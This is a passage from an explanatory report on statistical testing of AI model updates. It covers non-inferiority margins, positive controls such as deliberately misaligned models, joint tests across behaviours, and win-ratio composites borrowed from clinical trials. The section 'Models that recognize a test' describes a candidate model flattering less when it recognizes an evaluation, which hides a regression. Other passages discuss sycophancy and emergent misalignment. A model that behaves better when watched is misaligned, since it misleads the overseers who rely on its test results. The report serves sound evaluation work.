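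Mixtures give the developer the most control over the size of the regression. The developer takes the incumbent's responses and replaces a randomly chosen share of them with a bad model's responses to the same prompts. The resulting regression is

share replaced × (bad model's rate − incumbent's rate).

If the incumbent flatters in 10% of cases and the bad model in 60%, replacing 8% of the incumbent's responses with the bad model's produces a four-point regression, and replacing 16% produces an eight-point one. The remaining responses should come from a fresh run of the incumbent. If they were exact copies of the responses used for comparison, the simulated candidate would disagree with the incumbent on far fewer prompts than a real candidate would, and a paired test would look too precise.

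Mixtures are good for checking the sample size and the statistical analysis, but they can't show whether the grader detects subtle flattery. If the grader catches 90% of the bad model's flattery, it will on average catch 90% of that model's flattery in every mixture. A candidate that becomes slightly more flattering in many conversations could still go undetected. The developer needs other controls, such as weaker system prompts or shorter fine-tuning, to vary how obvious the flattery is.

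### Validation on deliberately altered models

Researchers have validated several recent tests on models altered to misbehave, but most of the altered models differed greatly from the originals. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present *Bloom*, an open-source tool that generates and grades conversations designed to bring out a chosen behavior. They wrote ten system prompts that each gave Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 a different quirk, and hid them from the models that ran and graded the conversations. With 50 conversations per model, Bloom distinguished the altered model from the original for nine of the ten quirks.

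The test's one miss was on self-promotion, but in the transcripts the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was no difference to detect. A developer should therefore check that the altered model is really worse before blaming the test for a miss.

Bloom's sensitivity also depended on which model played the user. For a quirk called "increasing pep", the altered and unaltered models differed by about six points on the ten-point scale with most simulated users, but by only one point with GPT-5. A developer who changes the simulated user should repeat the validation, as they would after changing the grader.

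*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a much easier check. On a multiple-choice test of misalignment, GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when its system prompt asked it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when the prompt asked for misaligned answers. This confirms that the questions have recognizable bad answers. With a four-point margin, however, the check shows only that the test registers more than about 4% of a regression.

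Fine-tuned controls tend to be less extreme. Training a model on narrow examples of harmful behavior can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models trained on medical, financial and sports material, respectively, based on 1,344 responses from each. These rates are still far above a margin of a few percentage points.

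*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a published misaligned model as a positive control, and planned to stop the study unless that model gave misaligned answers at least 15% of the time. It scored 24.0% at first and 27.9% when scored again later, while none of the unaltered model's 400 responses were misaligned. In a shorter check, three published misaligned models scored 6.7%, 17.5% and 29.2%. The lowest-scoring model would have missed the 15% requirement, so a developer who sets such a threshold needs to know how often the chosen control normally gives misaligned answers.

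Weaker controls are more relevant to small margins, but small tests often miss them. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a test in which a model answers 72 questions at successive points during fine-tuning, and a checkpoint counts as "dangerous" if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned. Checkpoints like these could serve as graded controls. But if a checkpoint's true rate is 8% and its answers are independent, it has about a 31% chance of giving four or fewer misaligned answers and avoiding the "dangerous" label.

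It can also be unclear what caused a weak control's faults. *Position* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences, and its grader classed 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent responses as misaligned. Earlier work had found 4.0% after training on malicious code. A developer who fine-tunes a weak control should therefore fine-tune a second copy of the original model on harmless data in the same way. If both do equally badly, the test may be detecting the effects of fine-tuning rather than the intended fault.

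The method used to train the controls may matter too. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites evidence that results from interpretability research, which studies models' internal workings, depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the altered models. That research didn't concern release tests, but their results could also depend on the training method, so it is safer to use controls made in more than one way.

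### Prompts that are too easy

A test is saturated when its prompts no longer separate better models from worse ones. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) compares two methods of prompting models to reason about ethical questions. On an older type of sycophancy test, almost every rate was zero across 720 responses. On ten ELEPHANT prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the user's framing half the time with one method and never with the other. The sample is tiny, but the result shows how two methods can look identical on one test and different on another.

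A failure rate of zero for both the incumbent and the candidate could mean that both are good or that the prompts are too easy. A positive control, such as a model known to flatter users, can distinguish between these explanations. If that model also scores zero, the developer needs harder prompts. A very high failure rate is also a problem, because an incumbent that fails 97% of the time can't become four points worse.

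The system prompt can weaken a control too. Under the baseline prompt that Pulipaka and colleagues used, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was sycophantic in 53.8% of 390 scenarios, compared with 27.4% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. If we treat the samples as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is 19.8 to 33.0 points, so Sol would be a valid positive control for Astra with a four-point margin. Under the accuracy-first prompt, the rates were 7.2% and 3.1%, and the interval was 1.0 to 7.2 points. Because that interval extends below four points, it doesn't show that Sol is worse by more than the margin. The smaller gap may be accurate for that prompt, but the developer would need a different control to show that the test works.

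### Models that recognize a test

A test can miss a regression if the candidate model behaves better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose the incumbent flatters in 10% of conversations, whether or not they are tests, and the candidate flatters in 16% of ordinary conversations. If the candidate recognizes half of the test prompts and never flatters on those, its measured rate is 8%. It appears to be two percentage points better than the incumbent, although it is six points worse in ordinary conversations.

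Most positive controls wouldn't reveal that a candidate behaves better when it recognizes a test. A model instructed to flatter will probably flatter in tests too, so it fails as expected, and the developer wrongly concludes that the test would also have caught the candidate. A withdrawn version is a somewhat better control because nobody built it to fail a test, but it may be worse than the candidate at recognizing tests.

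The developer can compare behavior in tests with behavior in use. During a limited release, people can grade randomly chosen conversations with both models without knowing which model wrote the responses. If the candidate looks better than the incumbent on the test prompts but worse in these conversations, the developer should not rely on the passing result. The difference might come from a different mix of topics rather than from the candidate recognizing the test, so the comparison should use conversations on the same topics as the test.

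## How is a model tested on many behaviors at once?

The tests described so far cover one behavior at a time, but a developer deciding whether to replace a model has to consider sycophancy, hallucination, tone and perhaps a dozen other behaviors together. The obvious rule is to run a non-inferiority test on each behavior and release the candidate only if it passes all of them. Under this rule, ten tests require more data than one, but each can use the same significance level as a single test, although many people assume it must be stricter.

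### The intersection-union test

Statisticians call this rule an intersection-union test. Roger Berger described it in 1982 for acceptance sampling, where a buyer accepts a batch of goods only if it meets several quality standards. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) used it to simplify the testing of generic drugs, which must be neither too weak nor too strong compared with the original. The two-sided equivalence test suggested earlier for tone is therefore an intersection-union test with two parts.

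Let dₖ be the true regression on behavior k and Δₖ its margin. The joint hypotheses are

H₀: dₖ ≥ Δₖ for at least one behavior

H₁: dₖ < Δₖ for every behavior.

If the developer tests each behavior at level α and requires a pass on all of them, the probability of releasing an unacceptable candidate is at most α. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the candidate is unacceptable. Then there is at least one behavior, say sycophancy, on which its regression is at or beyond the margin.
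2. The developer releases the candidate only if it passes every test, including the one for sycophancy.
3. The probability of passing every test therefore can't exceed the probability of passing the sycophancy test.
4. That probability is at most α, because the null hypothesis for sycophancy is true.

The proof doesn't depend on how the tests are related, so it holds if the results are independent, if they are strongly correlated, or if one grader scored the same responses for all ten behaviors.

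The actual false-pass rate is often far below α. When α is 2.5%, a candidate exactly at the margin on two behaviors with independent results passes both tests only 0.06% of the time. But this doesn't justify raising α, because a candidate could be at the margin on one behavior and excellent on the other nine, which would make its chance of release close to 2.5%.

Step 4 requires each test to be valid on its own. In the earlier example, an imperfect grader raised the false-pass rate for one behavior from 2.5% to 23%. If the candidate does well on all the other behaviors, the joint test will also pass it about 23% of the time.

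### When the significance level does need correcting

Suppose instead that a drug trial measures ten outcomes, and the investigators will claim success if the drug beats a placebo on any one of them. A useless drug now has ten chances to succeed, and if the outcomes are independent and each is tested at α = 2.5%, it succeeds on at least one 22% of the time. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of tests. Testing each outcome at 0.25% keeps the overall error rate at or below 2.5%.

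This second arrangement is called a union-intersection test, and people often confuse it with the first. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger corrects commenters who had attributed the wrong method to him and explains that only the union-intersection method needs a stricter significance level for each test.

A developer can slip from making one release decision to making separate claims about each behavior without noticing. Suppose a candidate fails on tone, so the developer keeps the incumbent but announces that the candidate was "non-inferior on nine of ten behaviors". The developer is now making nine separate claims, any of which could be false, and the proof doesn't cover them because it limits only the chance of a wrong release decision. Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction and note that a developer who needs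 all the individual confidence intervals to be correct at once must use wider ones.

### The cost in power

Each additional test gives an acceptable candidate another chance to fail. If ten tests are independent and an acceptable candidate has a 90% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To raise that chance to 90%, each test needs a power of 0.9^(1/10), or about 99%.

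The table shows how many cases per behavior this requires when the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent on every behavior and α = 2.5%. The last column compares that number with the number needed to test one behavior alone.

| Behaviors | Chance of passing all, at 90% power each | Power each test needs for 90% jointly | Cases needed per behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 1.0 times |
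| 5 | 59% | 97.9% | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 35% | 98.95% | 1.7 times |
| 20 | 12% | 99.5% | 1.9 times |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99.8% | 2.2 times |

In the earlier example with a 5% behavior rate and a one-point margin, a developer needs 10,000 cases per model for one behavior, but about 17,300 per model for each of ten behaviors. A developer who also divided α by ten would need about 24,900, with no more protection than the joint rule already provides.

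Adding behaviors quickly lowers the chance of passing, but the number of cases needed to restore it grows slowly. The required number of cases also grows slowly in Zhang and colleagues' sample-size formula for scores within a known range, because the number of behaviors appears only inside a logarithm.

The problem is bigger when a candidate is slightly worse on one behavior. With 17,300 cases per behavior, a candidate that is half a point worse on one behavior and equal on the other nine passes only about half the time, even though it is within the one-point margin. Since most updates make something slightly worse, the least favorable behavior will often determine whether a candidate passes.

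### Simulations with up to 32 tests

Zhang and colleagues simulated the joint rule on "slices" of an evaluation, such as languages or groups of customers, which play the same statistical role as behaviors. They set the margin at two points. Their harmful candidate was 2.2 points worse than the incumbent on one slice and eight points better on all the others, while their safe candidate was one point better on every slice. The table shows how often each candidate was released under each rule in 20,000 simulated evaluations with 512 cases per slice and α = 5%.

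| Rule | Candidate | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected harm | Harmful | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Intersection-union | Harmful | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Intersection-union with α divided | Harmful | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Intersection-union | Safe | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |
| Intersection-union with α divided | Safe | 96.0% | 15.7% | 0.0% |

The no-detected-harm rule divides α among the slices, so it becomes more permissive as slices are added. The intersection-union test uses the full 5% on every slice, and its false-pass rate stays below 5% however many slices there are. Dividing α in this test too would make it stricter than the developer asked for, and it would reject almost every good release.

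The safe candidate's fall from 96.0% to 23.9% is the loss of power described above. With 2,048 cases per slice, the intersection-union test released the safe candidate in almost every simulation, even with 32 slices. With 128 cases per slice, it released the candidate 48% of the time with one slice and 0.4% of the time with eight.

A safe candidate is more likely to pass on every slice when the results are correlated. When Zhang and colleagues made the results on all 32 slices depend on the same random numbers, the safe candidate passed 95.7% of the time instead of 24.2%, while the harmful candidate's chance of release stayed just under 3%. A developer who tests ten closely related behaviors therefore loses less power than the 35% figure suggests, but should not rely on this without evidence from earlier tests.

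### Why the number of candidates needs a correction

Developers often have several candidate models, such as checkpoints from one training run or versions trained with different settings. If they test all of them on the same data and release any that passes, they are more likely to release a harmful one.

Zhang and colleagues simulated up to 100 candidate models, each with a true loss of 2.05 points against a tolerance of two. A single candidate passed an uncorrected 5% test less than 5% of the time. With 100 candidates, at least one passed in 97.5% of simulations, so the developer would almost always have released a model that exceeded the tolerance. Dividing α by the number of candidates reduced that 97.5% to 3.0%.

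A harmful candidate must pass the test for every behavior, so adding a behavior can't make a false pass more likely. Adding a candidate can, because it creates another chance for a lucky result to lead to a release. With ten candidates and ten behaviors, the developer should therefore run every test at α/10 rather than α/100.

The simulated candidates had independent results, but checkpoints from the same training run resemble one another, so the real inflation would probably be smaller than 97.5%. The correction works whether or not the results are related.

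With ten candidates and α = 2.5%, the correction means testing at 0.25%, which takes about 1.6 times as many cases to keep 90% power on a single behavior. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this cost:

- **Choose one candidate in advance.** The developer compares the candidates on separate development data, as often as necessary, and then tests only the most promising one on fresh prompts.
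- **Test in a fixed order.** The developer ranks the candidates using development data, tests them in that order at the full α, and stops at the first failure. Any candidate that passed before then is eligible. No harmful candidate can pass unless the first harmful one in the order does, and that happens with probability at most α.

Fixed-order testing stops at the first failure, so a poor order leaves good candidates untested. Choosing a single candidate is simpler and probably suits most releases.

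Repairing a failed candidate is also a form of search. If the developer retrains it to fix the behavior that failed and tests it again on the same prompts, the test has influenced the new version. Zhang and colleagues treat a repair as a new attempt that needs new data or a sequential design planned beforehand. The same problem arises when a developer reuses a test over many releases.

### The digits experiments

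Zhang and colleagues' experiments with digits show how much data the full procedure can require. The researchers treated each of the ten digits as a slice and set a tolerance of three percentage points of accuracy. They made the candidate models by mixing the incumbent's weights with those of a network trained for longer.

In one experiment, the extra training used only the digits 0 to 4, which made the network forget the others and reduced its accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%. The best mixtures brought accuracy back to about 94.9%. In the other experiment, the extra training used all ten digits and raised accuracy to 95.9%, while the mixtures scored 95.4% to 95.7%. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment five times, and all ten runs ended with the incumbent still in place.

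The test was based on Hoeffding's inequality, which makes very few assumptions about the scores. With about 36 images per digit, it allowed for 41 percentage points of sampling error. To pass with a three-point tolerance, a candidate therefore had to score about 38 points higher than the incumbent. This was impossible because the incumbent was already right more than 90% of the time. Reducing the allowance to three points would have required about 6,658 images per digit, but the whole dataset contains only 1,797.

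A more efficient test would have needed fewer images, but still more than 36. If a candidate newly fails on 3% of a digit's images and corrects none, a sample of 36 has a one-in-three chance of containing none of the new failures.

Some of the rejections may also have been correct. On separate images, two of the ten chosen candidates each did worse on one digit, by 5.6 and 11.4 points. Those differences amount to only two and four images, so they could be chance. The rule is designed to keep the incumbent when the data are too sparse to tell a harmful candidate from a harmless one, as they were here.

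### Getting more power from the same budget

Testing five behaviors instead of ten lowers the number of cases needed per behavior by only about 12%. Dropping a single rare behavior can reduce the number of cases far more, because a behavior with a 0.1% rate and a 25% relative margin needs hundreds of thousands of them. However, rare behaviors are often tested because they are severe.

Developers may also want to leave a behavior out of the formal rule but still consider it informally. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) reports that experimenters at Spotify hesitate to include metrics that would need large samples. It argues that if those metrics still influence the decision, leaving them out only makes the company manage its risks less well.

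**Unequal margins** make sense when behaviors differ in how much harm they do. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) compared cheaper ways of training an image generator with an expensive one. A cheaper method passed only if it was within the margin on two benchmarks, 5.55 points on one and 2.25 on the other. One method scored 1.6 and 0.7 points lower than the expensive one and passed. Each margin was half of the expensive method's advantage over a method that used no outside feedback, so a worse baseline would produce a wider margin, the weakness described earlier.

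By contrast, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) applied one tolerance to five comparisons. It combined five sources of information to predict whether a model's answer was wrong, and required the combination to be within 0.02 AUROC of each source alone. A common tolerance is reasonable there because all five comparisons use the same outcome, whereas a four-point change in flattery isn't comparable to a four-point change in dangerous medical advice.

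A developer can also give the tests unequal power without reducing safety. Suppose nine behaviors can be graded cheaply and automatically, while the tenth needs human labels. If each of the nine tests has 99.9% power, the tenth needs only about 91% for the candidate to pass all ten 90% of the time. Each of the nine then needs 2.4 times as many cases as it would if it were the only test and had 90% power, but the tenth needs only 3% more.

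**Pooling related behaviors** reduces the number of tests by combining several rates into one, but an improvement in one behavior can hide a regression in another. Between the two Tülu checkpoints discussed earlier, giving way under pushback fell by 5.2 points, social sycophancy fell by 0.5 and matching users' opinions rose by 8.7. The average is a one-point increase, well within a four-point margin. Pooling is safe when the behaviors always move together, but if the test results also move together, separate tests lose little power. The developer should pool only when a loss on one behavior is acceptable in return for a gain on another.

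### Tiers of behaviors

Not every behavior needs the same rule. A developer can sort them into tiers before testing:

| Tier | Example | Rule | Effect of testing too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Encouraging suicide | No confirmed failures | A harmful candidate may pass |
| Gated | Abandoning correct answers | Non-inferior within a margin | A good candidate may fail |
| Monitored | Slightly formal tone | No significant regression | A harmful candidate may pass |

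The last column is a reason to put most important behaviors in the gated tier. For severe behaviors, the developer has to fix a minimum number of cases, since otherwise the model could pass only because too few cases were tested. Monitored behaviors have little protection against regressions, so this tier should contain only those whose regression the developer could tolerate and later reverse. The developer also has to assign the tiers in advance, because moving a failed behavior from gated to monitored would invalidate the test.

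Spotify uses a similar mixture for changes to its app. According to Schultzberg and colleagues, its system recommends releasing a change only if an A/B test meets four conditions:

- At least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, is significantly better.
- Every guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, is non-inferior within a margin.
- No metric is significantly worse, including those without a margin, such as the share of users who experience a crash.
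- No quality check finds a fault in the experiment, such as groups of the wrong size.

Spotify divides α by the number of success metrics, because success on any one of them is enough, but tests every guardrail at the full α. To protect power, it divides the permitted probability of rejecting a good change by the number of guardrails plus one, with a small further adjustment for the last two conditions.

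Schultzberg and colleagues simulated this rule with five success metrics and five guardrails, aiming for 80% power. When the metrics were independent and each test had 80% power, a good change passed all five guardrails only 33% of the time. With the corrections, that rose to 87%, and the change met all four conditions 86% of the time. When the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, it met all four 95% of the time, well above the 80% target, so the correction then requires more data than necessary.

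Spotify's first condition requires a benefit, which non-inferiority alone does not. A candidate model could be slightly worse on all ten behaviors and still pass every test, so a developer should also require evidence of some improvement. But a success metric can reward harmful behavior, as user ratings did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

Schultzberg writes in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* that new teams at Spotify usually start by checking guardrails only for significant harm, because this doesn't require them to choose a margin. Within a year, almost all of them switch to non-inferiority tests. He considers the weaker check much better than no guardrails. That is a fair argument for a team testing a new playlist feature, but it is less persuasive for a model with hundreds of millions of users, where the developer can take the time to learn how to set a margin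 before the release.

Spotify's third condition is the hardest to reconcile with a margin, because it applies to guardrails as well. It would block the earlier candidate that, with 5,000 cases per model, was both non-inferior and significantly worse. With enough data, it blocks any true regression, however small. Schultzberg and colleagues defend the condition as protection against unnecessarily wide margins. A developer who has based the margin on harm doesn't need this check for gated behaviors.

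## Can gains on one behavior offset losses on another?

Under the all-must-pass rule, no improvement in tone can make up for hallucination worsening beyond its margin. Clinical researchers also have composite methods, which let gains offset losses by combining several outcomes into one comparison. These methods can detect small benefits spread across many outcomes, but they can also favor a candidate that is worse on the outcome that matters most.

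### Comparing outcomes in pairs

Pocock, Ariti and colleagues (2012), in *The win ratio*, proposed their method for heart trials, where investigators usually counted whichever bad event happened to a patient first. That was often one of the less serious events. In a trial of the drug empagliflozin, such an analysis left out about 30% of cardiovascular deaths because the patients had already been in hospital with heart failure, according to Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*. The win ratio puts the most important outcome first:

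1. Pair a patient on the new treatment with one on the old.
2. Compare them on the most important outcome, such as death. If one did better, that patient wins and the comparison ends.
3. If they tie, compare them on the next outcome, and so on.
4. If they tie on every outcome, the pair is a tie.

The win ratio is the number of wins for the new treatment divided by the number of losses. Investigators can pair patients with similar risks or compare every patient in one group with every patient in the other. Two models' answers to the same prompt form a natural pair.

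Desirability-of-outcome ranking (DOOR), which Evans and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts by ranking whole outcomes. Hamasaki, He and colleagues (2025), in *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research*, apply it to DORI-05, a trial of two antibiotics, doripenem and levofloxacin, for urinary infections. The best outcome is to be alive with no adverse events, followed by one, two and three events, and the worst is death. The DOOR probability is the chance that a patient on the new treatment has the better outcome, with ties counted as half:

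DOOR probability = (pairs where the new treatment does better + ½ × ties) / all pairs.

Both methods belong to a framework called generalized pairwise comparisons. *Optimal treatment regimes for the net benefit of a treatment* (2025) describes the framework's key idea as ordering the possible outcomes. Each pair then scores +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The average score is the win difference, or net benefit. A DOOR probability of 0.5 corresponds to a win difference of zero.

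Ranking whole outcomes accounts for how often faults occur together, which separate rates do not show. If a model makes false claims in 10% of responses and flatters users in 10%, the share of responses with at least one fault could be anywhere from 10% to 20%. A composite can also have more statistical power than its components. In a trial of remdesivir for COVID-19, no individual outcome differed significantly between the drug and placebo, but all favored the drug. The DOOR probability was 53.3%, with a 95% interval of 50.8% to 55.9%.

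### A worse model that wins

Suppose the incumbent and the candidate answer the same 1,000 prompts, and the developer ranks false claims first, sycophancy second and tone third. The candidate wins a prompt on false claims if the incumbent makes a false claim and the candidate doesn't.

| Behavior | Candidate wins | Candidate loses | Still tied | Net wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 30 | 40 | 930 | −10 |
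| Sycophancy | 90 | 60 | 780 | +30 |
| Tone | 300 | 200 | 280 | +100 |
| Total | 420 | 300 | 280 | +120 |

The win ratio is 420/300 = 1.40. The win difference is 12 percentage points, and the matched version of the DOOR probability is (420 + 140)/1,000 = 0.56. Matsouaka and Coles (2020), in *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit*, show that testing whether wins equal losses in matched pairs is the same as McNemar's test. The paired standard error from earlier therefore applies, with wins and losses as the two kinds of discordant pair. It gives a 95% interval for the win difference of 6.8 to 17.2 points, so the candidate is clearly better on the composite. But it makes false claims on ten more prompts than the incumbent.

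The order of priorities applies only within a prompt. If the candidate makes a false claim that the incumbent avoids, it loses that prompt even if its tone is better. Across prompts, every win counts the same, so a slightly better tone on one prompt cancels a false claim on another. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, list this equal weighting among the method's faults.

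The candidate could get much worse on false claims and still have more wins than losses on the composite. Suppose it still wins 30 prompts on false claims and keeps the same proportions of wins and losses on sycophancy and tone among the prompts that remain tied. Its wins would exceed its losses until it made false claims on about 115 more prompts than the incumbent, a regression of 11.5 points.

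### Changing the order

The developer can't work out the effect of a new order from the table alone, because it shows sycophancy results only for the 930 prompts tied on false claims, and tone results only for the 780 tied on both false claims and sycophancy. Putting tone first requires tone grades for the other 220 prompts.

The number of ties stays at 280 in any order, because those prompts are tied on all three behaviors. Changing the order can change the verdict only on prompts where the behaviors conflict. If the candidate has the better tone on all 220 of the other prompts, the win ratio with tone first is 520/200 = 2.60. If it has the worse tone on all of them, the ratio is 300/420 = 0.71, and the incumbent wins. If the three behaviors are unrelated, the ratio is about 1.47, so the order hardly matters.

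Moving false claims to the bottom also makes the regression harder to see. If the behaviors are unrelated, only about 300 prompts are still tied when false claims are compared, and the candidate's net loss on false claims shrinks from ten prompts to three. *Priority-Standardized Net Benefit* (2026) explains that an outcome counts only when a pair ties on everything above it, so the result depends on how rare and noisy the higher outcomes are, as well as on their order. Grader errors have a similar effect. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of accurate responses from each model independently, its errors will decide about 9.5% of the prompts on which neither model made a false claim, before sycophancy or tone is considered.

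The order is a value judgment. *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints* notes that patients and physicians rank outcomes differently, yet most trials have relied on clinicians to rank them. Investigators can also be unsure of the order. In ATTRibute-CM, a heart drug trial, they changed the planned order or choice of outcomes twice while it was running.

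Fixing the order in advance prevents a developer from choosing a favorable one later, but it doesn't ensure that the order is right. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (Li, Fan and Yang, 2026) suggests listing every acceptable order in advance and requiring a benefit under all of them. This is another intersection-union test, so each order can be tested at the full significance level. In one of the paper's simulations, the treatment looked beneficial under one order and harmful under another. A test of a single chosen order declared a benefit in 20% of trials with 150 patients per group and 37% of trials with 300 per group, while the test of all orders almost never declared one.

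This protection reduces power. When the treatment had a weak benefit under every order, the stricter test detected it in only 19% of the larger trials, compared with 92% for a strong benefit. For a model update, the method suits disagreements about how to rank behaviors of similar importance, such as formality and length. It doesn't prevent minor gains from outweighing serious losses, since the candidate in the example could win under every order.

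DOOR offers a more explicit way to state the trade-off. In the partial-credit analysis described by Hamasaki and colleagues, the best outcome earns 100 points, the worst earns zero, and investigators choose a grade for each outcome in between, then compare the two groups' average grades. In DORI-05, 70.3% of patients on doripenem had no adverse events, compared with 67.6% on levofloxacin, but more doripenem patients had two events. Doripenem's average is 0.7 points higher if one event earns 50 points and two earn 25, but 0.7 points lower if they earn 90 and 50. Both differences are small, but the choice of grades can determine which drug looks better. A grading key is a simple kind of loss function, and readers can substitute their own values.

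### When minor outcomes decide the result

Serious outcomes are often rare, so most pairs tie on them and a minor outcome decides the result. Pocock and colleagues' 2024 review describes the DAPA-MI trial, which tested the drug dapagliflozin after heart attacks. Deaths and hospitalizations were rarer than expected, so the investigators switched to a list of seven outcomes that ended with weight loss. The win ratio was 1.34, with an interval of 1.20 to 1.50. Weight loss contributed almost five points to the win difference, far more than any other outcome, while the drug showed no effect on the original measure of cardiovascular death and heart-failure hospitalization.

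The outcome at the bottom of the list may also be the least reliable. In TRILUMINATE, a trial of a heart-valve repair, the win ratio was 1.48. The win differences were +0.8 points for death or valve surgery, −3.0 for hospitalization and +14.4 for a questionnaire about patients' health. The patients knew which treatment they had received, and this could have influenced their answers. Tone grades have a similar weakness when the grader can recognize which model wrote a response.

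The usual reply is to publish the win difference for each outcome, as Pocock and colleagues recommend. In the worked example, readers would then see that 100 of the 120 net wins came from tone and that the candidate lost on false claims. This helps readers, but it doesn't change the release decision if the developer releases any model with a win ratio above one.

Conversely, a trivial difference in the top outcome can outweigh everything below it. *Win Time In Favor of Treatment (WINFT) for Hierarchical Endpoints* (2026) gives an example with five patients per group. The control group scores better because its worst events happened slightly later, although it had most of the other events during the first 16 months. Similarly, if a developer ranks the number of false claims in long responses above tone, a model with 11 false claims would beat a model with 12.

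A threshold for what counts as a win can prevent this. In EMPULSE, another trial of empagliflozin, investigators treated differences of less than five points on a symptom questionnaire as ties. Changing the threshold to anything from zero to 15 points barely affected the p-value. A larger threshold on an outcome at the top of the list could matter more, because more pairs would be decided by lower-ranked outcomes.

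### Ties and absolute harm

A win ratio of 1.40 can come from 420 wins and 300 losses in 1,000 prompts or from 42 wins and 30 losses in 100,000. The ratio leaves out ties, so it hides the difference between a change that affects most prompts and one that affects almost none. The win odds include them:

win odds = (wins + ½ × ties) / (losses + ½ × ties).

In the worked example, the win odds are 560/440 = 1.27. With 42 wins and 30 losses in 100,000, they are about 1.0002. Pocock and colleagues consider the win odds uninformative and prefer to report the win ratio with the win difference. The win difference is 12 percentage points in the first case and 0.012 in the second. Hamasaki and colleagues go further and advise against ratios whenever several outcomes are combined, because each outcome has a different baseline.

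For a release decision, the win difference is the better summary, but it still doesn't show the absolute harm on each behavior. The candidate leads by 12 points even though its rate of false claims is one point higher. Even if users prefer its tone, a million similar prompts a day would produce 10,000 more responses with false claims.

### Verdicts that go in circles

Pairwise comparisons can produce a loop, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Demler and Demler (2023), in *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio*, found such a loop among the four groups of a trial with 25,371 participants, although the differences were very small. They also showed that larger samples don't necessarily remove loops. For independent patients, the win ratios in a three-way loop can't all exceed about 1.62.

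Loops can be stronger when models answer the same prompts. In this example, each row covers a third of the prompts, and a false claim is worse than flattery.

| Prompts | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | No fault | Flattery | False claim |
| Second third | False claim | No fault | Flattery |
| Last third | Flattery | False claim | No fault |

Model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two thirds of the prompts. Each win ratio is 2.0, yet all three models make false claims a third of the time and flatter a third of the time. A developer who released any model with a win ratio above 1 against the current model could replace C with B, B with A, and A with C without reducing either fault.

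The ordinary DOOR probability compares every response from one model with every response from the other, so it would be exactly 0.5 for each pair of models here. Comparing behavior rates avoids loops because rates are numbers on a single scale, so a developer who uses matched comparisons should check them against the rates.

### Margins and gates

A non-inferiority margin on a composite limits how far losses may exceed wins. Since a higher win difference is better, the candidate passes if

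observed win difference − z × standard error > −Δ.

Pocock and colleagues say that the win ratio can be adapted to non-inferiority trials once investigators have defined a suitable margin, but as of 2024 they had not published the details. A margin on the ratio would be hard to interpret because the win difference it permits depends on how many prompts have a winner. Requiring a win ratio above 0.8 permits a win difference down to about −1.1 percentage points if 10% of prompts have a winner, but down to about −8.9 points if 80% do.

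A margin on the win difference avoids that problem, but it is still hard to justify by harm, because the same four points could represent four false claims per 100 prompts or four slightly stiff replies. In the worked example, with the same gains on sycophancy and tone, a four-point margin on the composite would allow a 15-point regression in false claims. This doesn't break the European rule against widening a margin for expected benefits, because the gains are measured, but the protection against false claims is just as weak.

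DORI-05 shows with real data that gains on one outcome can offset losses on another. Doripenem's DOOR probability was 51.0% (interval 47.6% to 54.3%). The lower end corresponds to a win difference of −4.8 points, so doripenem would be non-inferior on the composite with a five-point margin. It also led to fewer treatment failures but 4.8 points more infectious complications (interval about 2.0 to 7.6 points). Whether the reduction in failures makes up for the added complications depends on how severe the complications were.

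Hamasaki and colleagues would rather ask whether a treatment is superior in its overall balance of benefits and harms than whether it is non-inferior on one measure of efficacy. They also expect investigators to analyze every component separately. For a model update, a developer can make those separate analyses binding:

1. Apply the zero-failure rule to the most severe behaviors.
2. Test other important behaviors, such as false claims, against their own non-inferiority margins.
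3. If the candidate passes, test whether its win difference on the composite is above zero.

The candidate has to pass every step, so the significance level needs no correction, and the third step supplies evidence of improvement.

With a two-point margin for false claims, the candidate in the worked example fails at the second step because the upper confidence bound on its regression is 2.6 points, even though the observed regression is one point. If the true regression is one point and the models continue to disagree on 7% of prompts, the developer needs about 7,400 prompts for a 90% chance of passing. If the candidate passes, the developer can base the release decision on the improvements in sycophancy and tone, but those improvements can't offset a regression in false claims larger than the margin.

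False claims should stay at the top of the composite even after the candidate passes the separate test for them, so that a regression within the margin still counts against it. The remaining behaviors should be ones the developer is willing to trade one for one. Tone and length probably qualify, but tone and dangerous medical advice do not.

### How model win rates differ

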